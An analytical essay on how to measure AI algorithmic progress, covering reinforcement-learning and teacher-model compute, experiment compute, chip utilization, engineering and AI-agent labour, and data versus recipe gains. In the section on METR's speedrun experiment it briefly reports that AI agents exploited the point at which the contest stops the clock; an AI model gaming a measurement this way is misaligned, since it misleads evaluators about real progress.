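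It is hard to know how much compute a given company uses for reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's o-series, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. If the true share rose from 1% to 30%, the growth factor for total compute would be 1.29 times that for pretraining compute. An analyst who omitted the extra training would overstate the residual by 29%, which is small next to the other uncertainties. But if reinforcement learning grew from almost nothing to match pretraining, the error would be a factor of two.

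Only developers have much of this information. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals, so that auditors could verify an agreement to slow AI development. The published totals would combine experiments, data generation and filtering, and training into one category, so an analyst counting inputs would need the more detailed log, which records the code and datasets behind each research job. The totals would separately show idle chips and answers written for customers that the company later trains on. Since the company would have generated those answers anyway, an analyst could reasonably count only the compute used to select and process them as an input to the model, as long as the treatment is the same every year.

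### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Teacher models can cause a much larger error than any other item. A developer may train the new model, called the student, on text the teacher generated or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next in the original text, so the student can learn more from each example.

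DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, is a well-known early case. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's own training would conclude that the compute needed for nearly the same performance had fallen by a factor of 33 in about a year. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT to train it, so the total compute was about 103% of BERT's.

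Counting all of BERT's training compute toward DistilBERT, the student model distilled from it, seems excessive, since Google built BERT for its own purposes and many other people used it. The right amount to count depends on how many students share the teacher. In a hypothetical example, a teacher takes 100 units of compute to train. Each student takes 3 units to train, plus 2 to run the teacher to generate the student's training data. Without a teacher, reaching the student's capability would also take 100 units.

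| Treatment of the teacher | Compute charged to one student | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored completely | 3 | 33× |
| Charged in full to one student | 100 + 2 + 3 = 105 | 0.95× |
| Shared equally among 20 students | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 10× |

Counting all of the teacher's compute toward a student is appropriate for estimating what a developer starting from nothing would need to build one such model. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is better for an account of a company or the whole industry, because the shares then add up to the compute that developers actually used. If a suitable teacher already exists and its owner lets others use it, the next student takes only 5 units of compute. That is the relevant figure for estimating how soon a small group could have enough compute to reach a given capability, but it is a poor measure of research productivity.

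Dividing a teacher's compute among its students can distort efficiency estimates, because each student's share depends on how many students there are. Suppose developers go from training 5 students per teacher to training 20. The compute counted for each student falls from 25 units to 10, and efficiency appears to rise 2.5×, although no method has improved. Adding up the compute for all of a company's models, with each teacher counted once, avoids this problem. Similarly, when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once.

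Teacher models are harder to trace when they belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Generating those answers would have taken about 2 × 10²² FLOP if each ran to 2,000 tokens and the teacher had the 450 billion active parameters that Nesov guesses for Opus 4. On the same guesses, training the teacher took about 3,000 times as much. Counting the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train the teacher, therefore hardly corrects the error in the student's total.

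### Catching up and moving the frontier

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability because the student learns from a model that already has it. A student that only imitates its teacher has no way to learn what the teacher cannot do. If every developer stopped training new teachers and only distilled existing ones, the compute needed to match today's best performance would keep falling for some time, but the best performance would improve little.

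Developers can go further by combining a teacher with another source of information. If a teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts and a grader picks out the correct solution, a student trained on such solutions may solve similar problems most of the time. The improvement then comes from the grader and the compute used on the nine failed attempts, so an estimate should count both. Distillation can also help improve frontier models indirectly, since a model that needs less compute leaves more for other work.

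Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls are therefore especially likely to include teachers' compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives one of the highest such estimates. For each level of capability, it identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median trend across levels, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. The essay calls this catch-up progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier, and forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

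Choosing the model with the least estimated compute at each capability level tends to select distilled models and models whose compute Epoch AI, the source of the compute figures, has underestimated. Both effects can make the trend too steep if they strengthen over time, so this evidence does not support using 60× a year as the productivity of frontier research.

Even so, the uncounted compute used by teacher models probably doesn't explain most of the residual. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. The exclusion is imperfect because developers don't always disclose what they trained on, but these studies should have found much slower progress if teachers' compute were the main explanation.

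### Experiments

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated the breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

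The 10% figure does not depend much on that assumption. The share would be about 12% if OpenAI had charged the research compute to a single year, and about 8% if it had spread the cost over three years. The estimate for GPT-4.5 matters more, because that one model cost nearly $400 million at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices. The documents dated from September 2024, so the spending figures for the last quarter were projections.

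Denain and Wu later repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and outsiders know little about how those were trained. Leaving them out lowers the figure to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only rented compute. Even so, final runs used a minority of the compute at all three companies, although the largest spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

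These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably less uneven. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix failed jobs, whereas a developer tries to keep them in use throughout a final run. If experiments achieved half the utilization of final runs, final runs that received 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates compute, and gives a first snapshot. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category separates experiments from final runs, and a single week would be a poor guide to that division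 anyway, because a large run can last for months.

Experiment compute belongs in the account of research by the previous section's test, even though it costs far more than the final run, because a developer can use a successful method in later models without repeating the experiment. A rival that learns the result can also skip the experiment. This suggests that companies behind the frontier will devote a larger share of their compute to final runs, because others have already done many of the experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

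Research depends on experiment compute as well as labour. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. If a company triples its research compute and keeps its labour the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. An analyst who ignored the compute would conclude that the researchers had become 1.6 times as productive.

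Whether we count all research and development compute or only final runs affects the residual only if experiments and final runs grow at different rates. Suppose a company's total research and development compute grows from 100 units to 400 in a year, while the part used for final runs grows from 20 to 40. If effective compute, measured from the final runs, grows 24×, the residual is 24 ÷ 2 = 12×. Dividing by the fourfold growth in total compute instead gives 6×, but this already removes part of the growth in experiments. A forecaster who then used the growth in experiments to explain the 6× would remove that part twice. It is clearer to report that efficiency rose 12×, and that the company increased its experiment compute 4.5×, from 80 units to 360, to achieve this.

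Runs that prepare for one particular model are harder to classify. Developers often train smaller versions of a planned model to check its settings, and they may have to do this again whenever the design or scale changes. The work they must repeat for every model belongs with the final run, and work that yields general lessons belongs with research. Outsiders have no data to separate the two, and Epoch AI leaves all such runs out of its final-run figures. An analyst who does the same should at least check that the figure used for "research and development compute" excludes the final runs, since companies and journalists usually report research and final-run compute together.

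## Correcting for hardware utilization and engineering effort

Any improvement in chip utilization, like that from the faster attention kernel in the earlier table, counts as growth in compute if the analyst measures compute in FLOP, but can be counted in the residual if the analyst uses chip-hours or dollars. The size of this effect depends on how much utilization has changed over time.

### Where a faster training run appears

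Suppose a company trains one model this year and another next year, each on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Between the runs, its engineers either raise utilization from 30% to 36%, which makes training 1.2× faster, or switch most of the calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which makes training 1.5× faster but slightly less accurate. The table shows where each gain appears if nothing else changes.

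| How the analyst counts compute | Utilization rises from 30% to 36% | Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | Compute grows 1.2×; residual unchanged | Compute grows 1.5×; residual falls a little, because the operations are less precise |
| Chip-hours, at an assumed constant utilization | Compute unchanged; residual grows 1.2× | With the 16-bit peak in both years, residual grows almost 1.5×; with the 8-bit peak in the second year, compute appears to double and residual falls to about 0.75× |
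| Dollars | Residual grows 1.2×, times any gain from cheaper chips | Residual grows almost 1.5×, times any gain from cheaper chips |

All three methods can be correct, but they suit different questions. A forecaster can use a residual measured against dollars to work out how much more capability a fixed budget will buy. It is a poor measure of AI research because chip designers produced part of it. If FLOP per dollar improves by 30% a year, the 1.2× gain in utilization becomes a residual of 1.56×.

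Chip and software improvements are also hard to separate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V3 trained at 368 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia H100 and 1,233 trillion on each newer GB300. That is 3.4 times as fast, although the newer generation's peak 16-bit speed is only about 2.3 times as high. Better software, faster links between chips and shorter number formats could all have contributed to the rest of the speedup.

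### Shorter numbers

Chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, but a FLOP count doesn't reflect how many bits the numbers have. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, after tests on smaller models in which accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 39% utilization on 2,048 chips, calculated from the chips' 16-bit peak. The same speed is a little under 20% of the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high. An analyst who multiplies chip-hours by the 8-bit peak and 39% utilization would therefore get about twice the true compute.

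The loss of accuracy is larger with 4-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained in several number formats on up to 160 billion tokens. With 16-bit numbers, each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second. One 4-bit version processed 37,200, almost twice as many, but its final training loss was 2.11% higher. A more cautious version used Nvidia's software and kept the last four blocks of the model in 16-bit numbers. It was 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit training, and its loss was 0.87% higher.

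To find the net gain, an analyst has to convert the extra loss into compute. If every tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by 11%, for example, a 2.11% higher loss would equal having 1.5 times less compute. The first version's speed advantage would shrink from 1.98× to about 1.3×, and the cautious version's to about 1.2×. The 11% is an assumption, and the net gain could differ on benchmarks, where Hu found that the formats ranked differently than on training loss.

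Hu's faster version also reached 86.3% utilization measured against the 16-bit peak. At about 43,000 tokens per second, it would have passed 100% while the chip was still below its 4-bit peak. These percentages are useful for comparing speeds on one type of chip, but they don't show how close the engineers are to the chip's limit.

Number formats can also lead to double counting. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes imagines that Anthropic buys chips that support a shorter number format and its staff adapt their training methods to it, cutting costs by a factor of 1.3. The staff might call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider would see chips with more FLOP per dollar. Both descriptions are reasonable, but multiplying the company's estimate of algorithmic progress by the outsider's estimate of hardware progress counts the factor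 of 1.3 twice.

### The published record of utilization

A commenter on Byrnes's essay collected hardware utilization figures from five well-known training projects: 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for ByteDance's MegaScale and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The rise from 30% to 55% in five years is a gain of 1.13× a year. An analyst who had assumed constant utilization over those years and measured a residual of 6× a year would get 5.3× after correcting for this gain.

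A gain of this kind also can't continue for long. A company starting at 55% utilization could become at most 1.8 times faster before reaching 100%, which would take about five years at 1.13× a year. The real limit is lower, because chips spend time moving data and waiting for one another, so no training run gets close to 100%.

The 30% starting figure from *Megatron-LM* (2019) is for a single chip, so it is less comparable with the others than it looks. On 512 chips, training ran at 74% of the speed that perfect scaling from one chip would have given, which implies a utilization of about 22%. Starting from 22%, utilization rose by a factor of 1.20 a year to 2024. Most of that gain came by 2021, when *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues) reported 52% of peak on 3,072 chips.

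Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, reached 55.2% utilization on 12,288 chips, 1.34 times what they measured for Megatron-LM. Some of the gain came from changes to the model and its training, rather than from better software for running a given model. They changed the model to run two of its main operations at the same time, limited how far back in the text each token could look, and used an optimizer that tolerated batches four times as large, which removed 87.5% of one kind of idle time. An analyst could easily count the same changes as algorithmic progress.

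The choice of which operations to count can change a utilization estimate by about as much as an average year's progress. When a language model processes a text, each token uses information only from the tokens before it, so about half of the attention calculation is unnecessary. DeepSeek's 39% utilization figure excludes that half. Including it gives 44% for the same run.

Engineers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which takes about a third more operations without improving the model. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run on 256 chips whose reported utilization rose from 26% to 33%, apparently because its operators began to count the repeated work. Analysts should leave out the repeated operations when estimating the residual. If developers repeat more of their calculations each year and an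 analyst counts them, the analyst will overestimate the growth in compute and underestimate the residual.

Utilization figures from 2026 are mostly lower than those from 2024. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 31% to 40% of the 16-bit peak on up to 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips. These are the best speeds the team observed, in runs that assigned tokens at random to the parts of the model. When the model learned to assign the tokens itself, as it would in real training, one configuration ran about 9% slower.

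The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most complete recent account of a large training run. Utilization on 6,144 chips was 21% when training ran smoothly and 18% on average, because each restart began slowly. The company kept the progress from 77% of the 21.9 days and lost the rest to failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the chips' 16-bit peak. The 6ND rule, which estimates computation from the model's size and token count, gives about 13%.

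An analyst who knew the number of chips and days but assumed 35% utilization would have overestimated Beam's training compute by a factor of at least 2.5. Even 15%, the lowest utilization Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining, would have been slightly too high.

| Project | Year of report | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Megatron-LM* | 2019 | 1 (512) | 30% (about 22%) |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 2021 | 3,072 | 52% |
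| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2024 | 12,288 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 | 43% to 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | 2,048 | 39% or 44%, depending on the convention |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |
| Tao and colleagues | 2026 | 16 to 512 | 31% to 40% |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 | 21% in steady running, 18% on average |

Part of the decline comes from model design. The models in the 2026 rows are mixtures of experts, which need fewer FLOP per token, but the chips still have to store and update all the parameters. When Tao and colleagues first added experts to a model using software built for ordinary models, training slowed down even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

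A residual measured in FLOP can therefore exaggerate the practical benefit of such a design. Byrnes puts the efficiency gain from mixtures of experts at about 2×, or perhaps 3×. If the switch cut utilization from 40% to 20%, a 2× gain in FLOP would save no chip time. Tao and colleagues' figures suggest that good engineering can avoid most of this loss, but analysts should still check whether a method that saves FLOP also saves chip-hours.

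If leading companies' utilization has fallen in the same way, the correction reverses direction. Suppose utilization fell from 40% to 20% between two models, but an analyst assumed 40% for both. The analyst would overestimate the growth in compute by a factor of two and underestimate the residual by the same factor. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because the companies with the most capable models don't publish their utilization, and Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model.

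### Work that only keeps utilization from falling

Engineers may have achieved a lot since 2021 even though utilization has changed little. Larger clusters tend to be less efficient, and engineers have to find new ways to make up the loss.

One reason is that a developer often divides a model's layers among several groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. In each training step, the calculation passes down the line and then back up, so the last groups are idle at the start and end of the step, and the first groups are idle in the middle. If the developer uses more chips to run more of these lines but keeps the amount of text per step the same, each line gets less work and is idle for a larger share of the time. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports a test of this kind with a 352-billion-parameter model, in which utilization fell from 32.5% to 27.9% as the engineers added chips.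 *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a drop from 43% on 8,192 chips to 38% on 16,384, although the second figure is also for texts sixteen times as long.

Larger clusters also fail more often. Beam's pretraining recovered from interruptions 103 times, and each restart typically lost about an hour, including the time to return to nearly full speed. Reflection's engineers fixed several causes of lost time and used the improved software for the last fifth of the training steps. The share of time that produced lasting progress rose from 73% to 92%, so the same chips trained the model 1.26 times as fast. A utilization figure for steady running does not include any of this gain.

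Byrnes gives an example of how such work can end up in the residual. A company trains at 60% utilization, then buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40%, until the engineers restore it to 60%. The company might record their work as a 1.5× efficiency gain (60 ÷ 40). If the company doubled its chips, it now performs twice as many FLOP as before, but an analyst who multiplies the growth in chips by the engineers' gain would get 3×.

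Byrnes suspects that this partly explains the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Amodei included both new algorithms and better ways of running a model on the hardware. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that improvements of this kind multiplied to 3,000× or more over seven years, which is roughly what he takes Amodei to mean. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models, so he is guessing how a company accounts for these gains.

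In the first version of the essay, Byrnes put the gain from this kind of optimization at up to 20×. The commenter who collected the utilization figures replied that they had varied by less than 2× in six years. Byrnes accepted the figures and revised the essay. He kept the 20×, but now as an estimate of how much faster engineers could make one training setup on fixed hardware, starting from a hurried first attempt. He would expect about 3× if the starting point were many months later, after they had made the easiest improvements.

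The commenter's figure is the one to use when correcting a residual, because it describes how utilization changed as developers moved to new chips and larger clusters. Byrnes's 20× is closer to what a company would lose if it had never optimized its software. It is a rough guess, and another commenter doubted even 10×. FlashAttention, an attention kernel, made that operation about three times as fast, but most of a language model's computation is large matrix multiplications, which chips already handle fairly efficiently.

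This also affects estimates of research productivity. Suppose a company doubles its team of systems engineers, and the larger team keeps utilization at 40% while the cluster grows. If the analyst counts all of them as research staff, labour has grown without any increase in software progress measured in FLOP, so research appears less productive. It makes more sense to treat their work as part of the cost of using a larger cluster. By the earlier test, this work resembles an input, because the company has to pay for it again whenever the chips or cluster size change. If some of the engineers also develop reusable training methods, their hours have to be divided between research and the cost of using the cluster.

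### The price of a 1% speedup

Companies don't publish how many hours their engineers spend making training faster. The best public evidence of the effort required comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on FineWeb as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Their changes included new optimizers and model designs as well as faster code, so not all of the speedup came from better hardware utilization.

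In July 2026 METR estimated that the next 1% speedup costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together saved 9.8% of the training time. The contributors remembered spending about 142 hours on them, or 14 hours per 1%.

METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For records since January 2025, its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records with interviews, its estimates were more than a third too low, mainly because it had no information about the failed attempts. Multiplying its estimates by 1.58 to correct for this gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded up.

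METR found no clear rise in the price as the contest went on, although one would expect the remaining ideas to be harder to find. At $2,500 per 1%, halving the training time takes about 69 successive 1% reductions and costs roughly $170,000. Before January 2025, the price was only about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly applying techniques that others had already developed. Judging by the language model's estimates, an original idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one.

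METR's estimate of all the labour in the contest, $250,000 for 1,650 hours, therefore leaves out the research behind the ideas that contributors imported. When METR classified the records in April 2026, it attributed 6.7× of the 31× speedup to imported techniques, 3.0× to adapted ones and only 1.6× to ideas that contributors had invented themselves. The estimate also leaves out time that contributors spent thinking and talking between records, which one of them put at about 500 hours.

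It would be a mistake to apply the $2,500 price to a large company. It is the price of one more 1% improvement from a particular starting point, and METR doubts that it would stay constant over a much wider range. If it did, $1 million, far less than any leading company spends on engineers, would buy 400 such improvements, which compound to more than 50×.

Another reason is that testing is cheaper for contestants. A contestant can test an idea in about two minutes, and the two people METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. Testing a change to a frontier model can take millions of dollars of compute. Also, some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Eight chips in one machine have few of the communication problems and failures that occupy engineers on a large cluster.

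There is also an economic argument that the price must be much higher at the frontier. A 1% saving on a run like GPT-4.5's, which cost nearly $400 million, is worth almost $4 million. If engineers could still find such savings for $2,500 each, the company would keep paying for them until the next one cost far more. The $2,500 figure is better suited to comparing human and machine efforts on the same problem, which was METR's purpose for it.

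### Counting the work of AI agents

AI agents now write code and run experiments at AI companies, and measuring research labour by headcount leaves them out. Their work is an input under the earlier test, because the company pays for compute each time it uses them and can get more work by spending more. Even the utilization record includes some of this work. Tao and colleagues state that AI tools helped them write their training software and its kernels, so counting only the human authors' hours would understate the effort behind their results.

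The difficult part is valuing the agents' work. METR cites three figures. In the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, staff reported that the model made them about 4 times as productive. An earlier METR study found a self-reported gain of about 2×, and Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had led its staff to add 8 times as much code to their projects. METR urges caution about all three. People may misjudge how much faster they work, and writing 8 times as much code does not mean making 8 times as much research progress.

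The choice greatly affects how an analyst explains research progress. In Greenblatt's formula, which raises research labour to the power 0.55, multiplying labour by 2, 4 or 8 speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.5, 2.1 or 3.1. An analyst who counted only people would attribute the whole speedup to better ideas or more productive researchers.

METR's own experiment suggests a much smaller contribution from agents working alone. Its researchers started six models from a March 2026 speedrun record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. They retested the agents' solutions because some apparent improvements were only random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models produced no improvement.

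The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's came from changes worth keeping. For example, both agents had found ways to exploit the exact point at which the contest stops the clock. Much of the remaining work was adjusting settings, which is less likely to help with other models.

To compare the agents with people, METR calculated the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same speedup, which was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agent is the better investment only below that budget. These results depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% speedup from human work cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the budget for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

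The experiment probably understates what agents contribute inside companies. METR's agents worked without human help and had inefficient access to chips, and researchers who use agents as assistants might achieve more than either could alone. Newer models may also do better. But the task suited agents unusually well, because it had one clear goal and they could measure their progress within minutes.

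For most of the agents in METR's test, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost. An analyst who has counted all of a company's research compute has therefore already included most of what its agents use, and probably the compute that runs the agents themselves. Adding the agents as labour, valued at what the company spent on them, would count the same compute twice. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract the compute that runs the agents from research compute and count their work as labour. The compute for their experiments stays in research compute.

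## Separating better data from better algorithms

When an analyst counts only compute, the residual also includes the effect of better training data. In August 2025 Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, argued that better data accounts for a large part of the residual.

### Millidge's argument

Millidge wanted forecasters to divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of counting everything except compute as algorithms. In Millidge's experience, few purely algorithmic improvements have had a large effect. The most important was getting reinforcement learning to work on tasks with checkable answers, and even that depended on suitable tasks and on base models that could already solve some of them. Other algorithmic advances, such as the Muon optimizer, mattered much less than better data.

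The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which include large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text resembling the tests that developers use to compare models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and may well do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which those tests don't cover.

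This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger. A Qwen3 model therefore took more compute to train than a Llama 2 model of the same size, and an analyst has to subtract the gain from that extra compute before crediting the rest to data quality.

A comment on the forum LessWrong, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, describes a similar puzzle. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to match their performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short passage. None of the three used distillation or text chosen to resemble the benchmark, and the commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain the gap. Gopher's developers had filtered their web text with some care, so better data is a plausible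 explanation, although the training recipes also differed. Because Gopher was the oldest of the three, a trend fitted to them would show efficiency declining over time.

Millidge based the argument on experience, without detailed measurements, and suggested a way to test it. A researcher could train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, using the same compute every time. Millidge expected the change in data to make more difference than the change in recipe.

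### The experiment by Patel and Han

A year later, Patel and Han ran a version of this test by combining training recipes from different years with corpora from different years. The recipes span 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Patel and Han trained models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

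To turn scores into compute multipliers, Patel and Han plotted score against training compute and measured the distance between two curves along the compute axis. They reported a multiplier of 12.0× for better data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which means that a model trained on the new corpus could match the old corpus's score at that budget with about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The multiplier for better recipes was 3.7×. The yearly gains were 1.51× for data, 1.24× for recipes, and 1.57× when both improved together. The intervals around these figures cover only one standard deviation, so they are much narrower than the 95% intervals usual in this literature.

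If the gains from better data and better recipes were independent in units of compute, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But the total gain, at 1.57× a year for six years, is only about 15×. Reporting 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes as parts of one total therefore counts nearly a factor of three twice.

Patel and Han also found that a model in which recipe and corpus each add a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. Gains can add in points and still overlap in compute, because the two scales differ. Suppose better data adds six points, a better recipe adds three, and both together add nine. The compute multipliers would multiply exactly only if every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points. Multiple-choice scores seldom rise that evenly, because guessing alone gets some answers right and a model's score may barely move until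 it has had a fair amount of training. If the baseline's curve steepens with compute, the last three points require a smaller multiple of compute than the first three, and the joint gain falls short of the product. Noise in the scores and a real interaction between recipe and data could account for the remaining 12% of the variance.

### Dividing the joint gain

Since the separate gains overlap, the share of each depends on which the analyst introduces first. If the data improves first, it gets the full 12.0×, which leaves 15 ÷ 12.0 = 1.25× for recipes. If recipes improve first, they get 3.7× and leave about 4.1× for data. Neither order is more correct, so a fair division averages the two in logarithms. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value:

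$$\log m_{\text{data}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 12.0 + \log\frac{15}{3.7}\right]$$

| Order of introduction | Data | Recipes | Share of data, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipes first | 4.1× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0× | 2.15× | 72% |

Data therefore accounts for about 72% of the joint gain and recipes for 28%, equivalent to 1.38× and 1.14× a year. Even in the order least favourable to it, data provides slightly more than half. Patel and Han say that data brought 3.24 times as much efficiency as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. The division is correct, but the result doesn't give each factor's share of the gain, because the multipliers multiply rather than add.

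The table assumes that each single gain was measured from the 2019 baseline, with the data gain measured using the GPT-2 recipe and the recipe gain measured on OpenWebText. Patel and Han don't state what they held fixed. If they instead measured each gain with the other component at its 2025 level, the first two rows would in effect swap and the average would stay the same. A mixture of the two would be a bigger problem. If they improved the data under the 2019 recipe and then measured the recipe gain on a recent corpus, the two gains would be successive steps from 2019 to 2025, and their product would have to equal the joint gain. It doesn't, so the gap between 44× and 15× would point to measurement error.

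One of their remarks suggests that they compared recipes on FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 corpus, which is close to that case. If the two separate gains are used without adjustment, data accounts for 66% of their combined logarithm instead of 72%. Both figures support the conclusion that data mattered more, but the second digit of the share means little. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish the score and compute for all four combinations of old and new data and algorithms, since those are enough to calculate the split.

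### Why the choice of test matters

Patel and Han could not use pretraining loss, the usual measure for comparing training recipes, because loss on a fixed text depends partly on how closely that text resembles the training data. A model trained mainly on textbooks may predict forum posts worse than one trained on unfiltered data, even if it answers science questions well.

OpenAI's recent loss series, which Cotra and Denain analysed, has this weakness. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training data over the period, loss on its own codebase would fall faster than the models improved at anything else. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. These forecasts are most reliable when the kind of text in the training data changes little.

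Loss may not reflect an improvement even when the test text is good. Many filtering classifiers, such as those examined in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), score each page by its resemblance to a trusted collection. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that work on this method has found that it may raise benchmark scores without lowering loss on text considered high-quality.

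The correction for data therefore has to suit the way the residual was measured. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, about 3× a year, is based on loss, so it may include little of the data improvement that shows up in OLMES scores. Dividing it by Patel and Han's data gain could remove an improvement it never included. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of 6× is based on benchmarks, so it is a better candidate for the correction.

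Benchmarks have the opposite fault, because developers can choose data to suit them. FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages, and several standard tests consist of exam questions. UltraFineWeb goes further by training a classifier to recognize text that improves results. Both practices are legitimate and can work without copying test questions into the corpus. But a corpus that raises school science scores as much as a 12× increase in compute may bring a much smaller gain in writing software or following a long argument.

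One check is to give old and new models the same practice before the test. Researchers tried this with 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems. Models trained after November 2023 had scored much better than older ones with the same pretraining compute, but the difference disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all of them on enough examples of the task. That result supports Millidge's suspicion about Qwen3 and is a problem for anyone who treats benchmark gains as a measure of research productivity. It covers only two tests, though, and skill that a model gains from relevant practice is still useful to people who need that skill.

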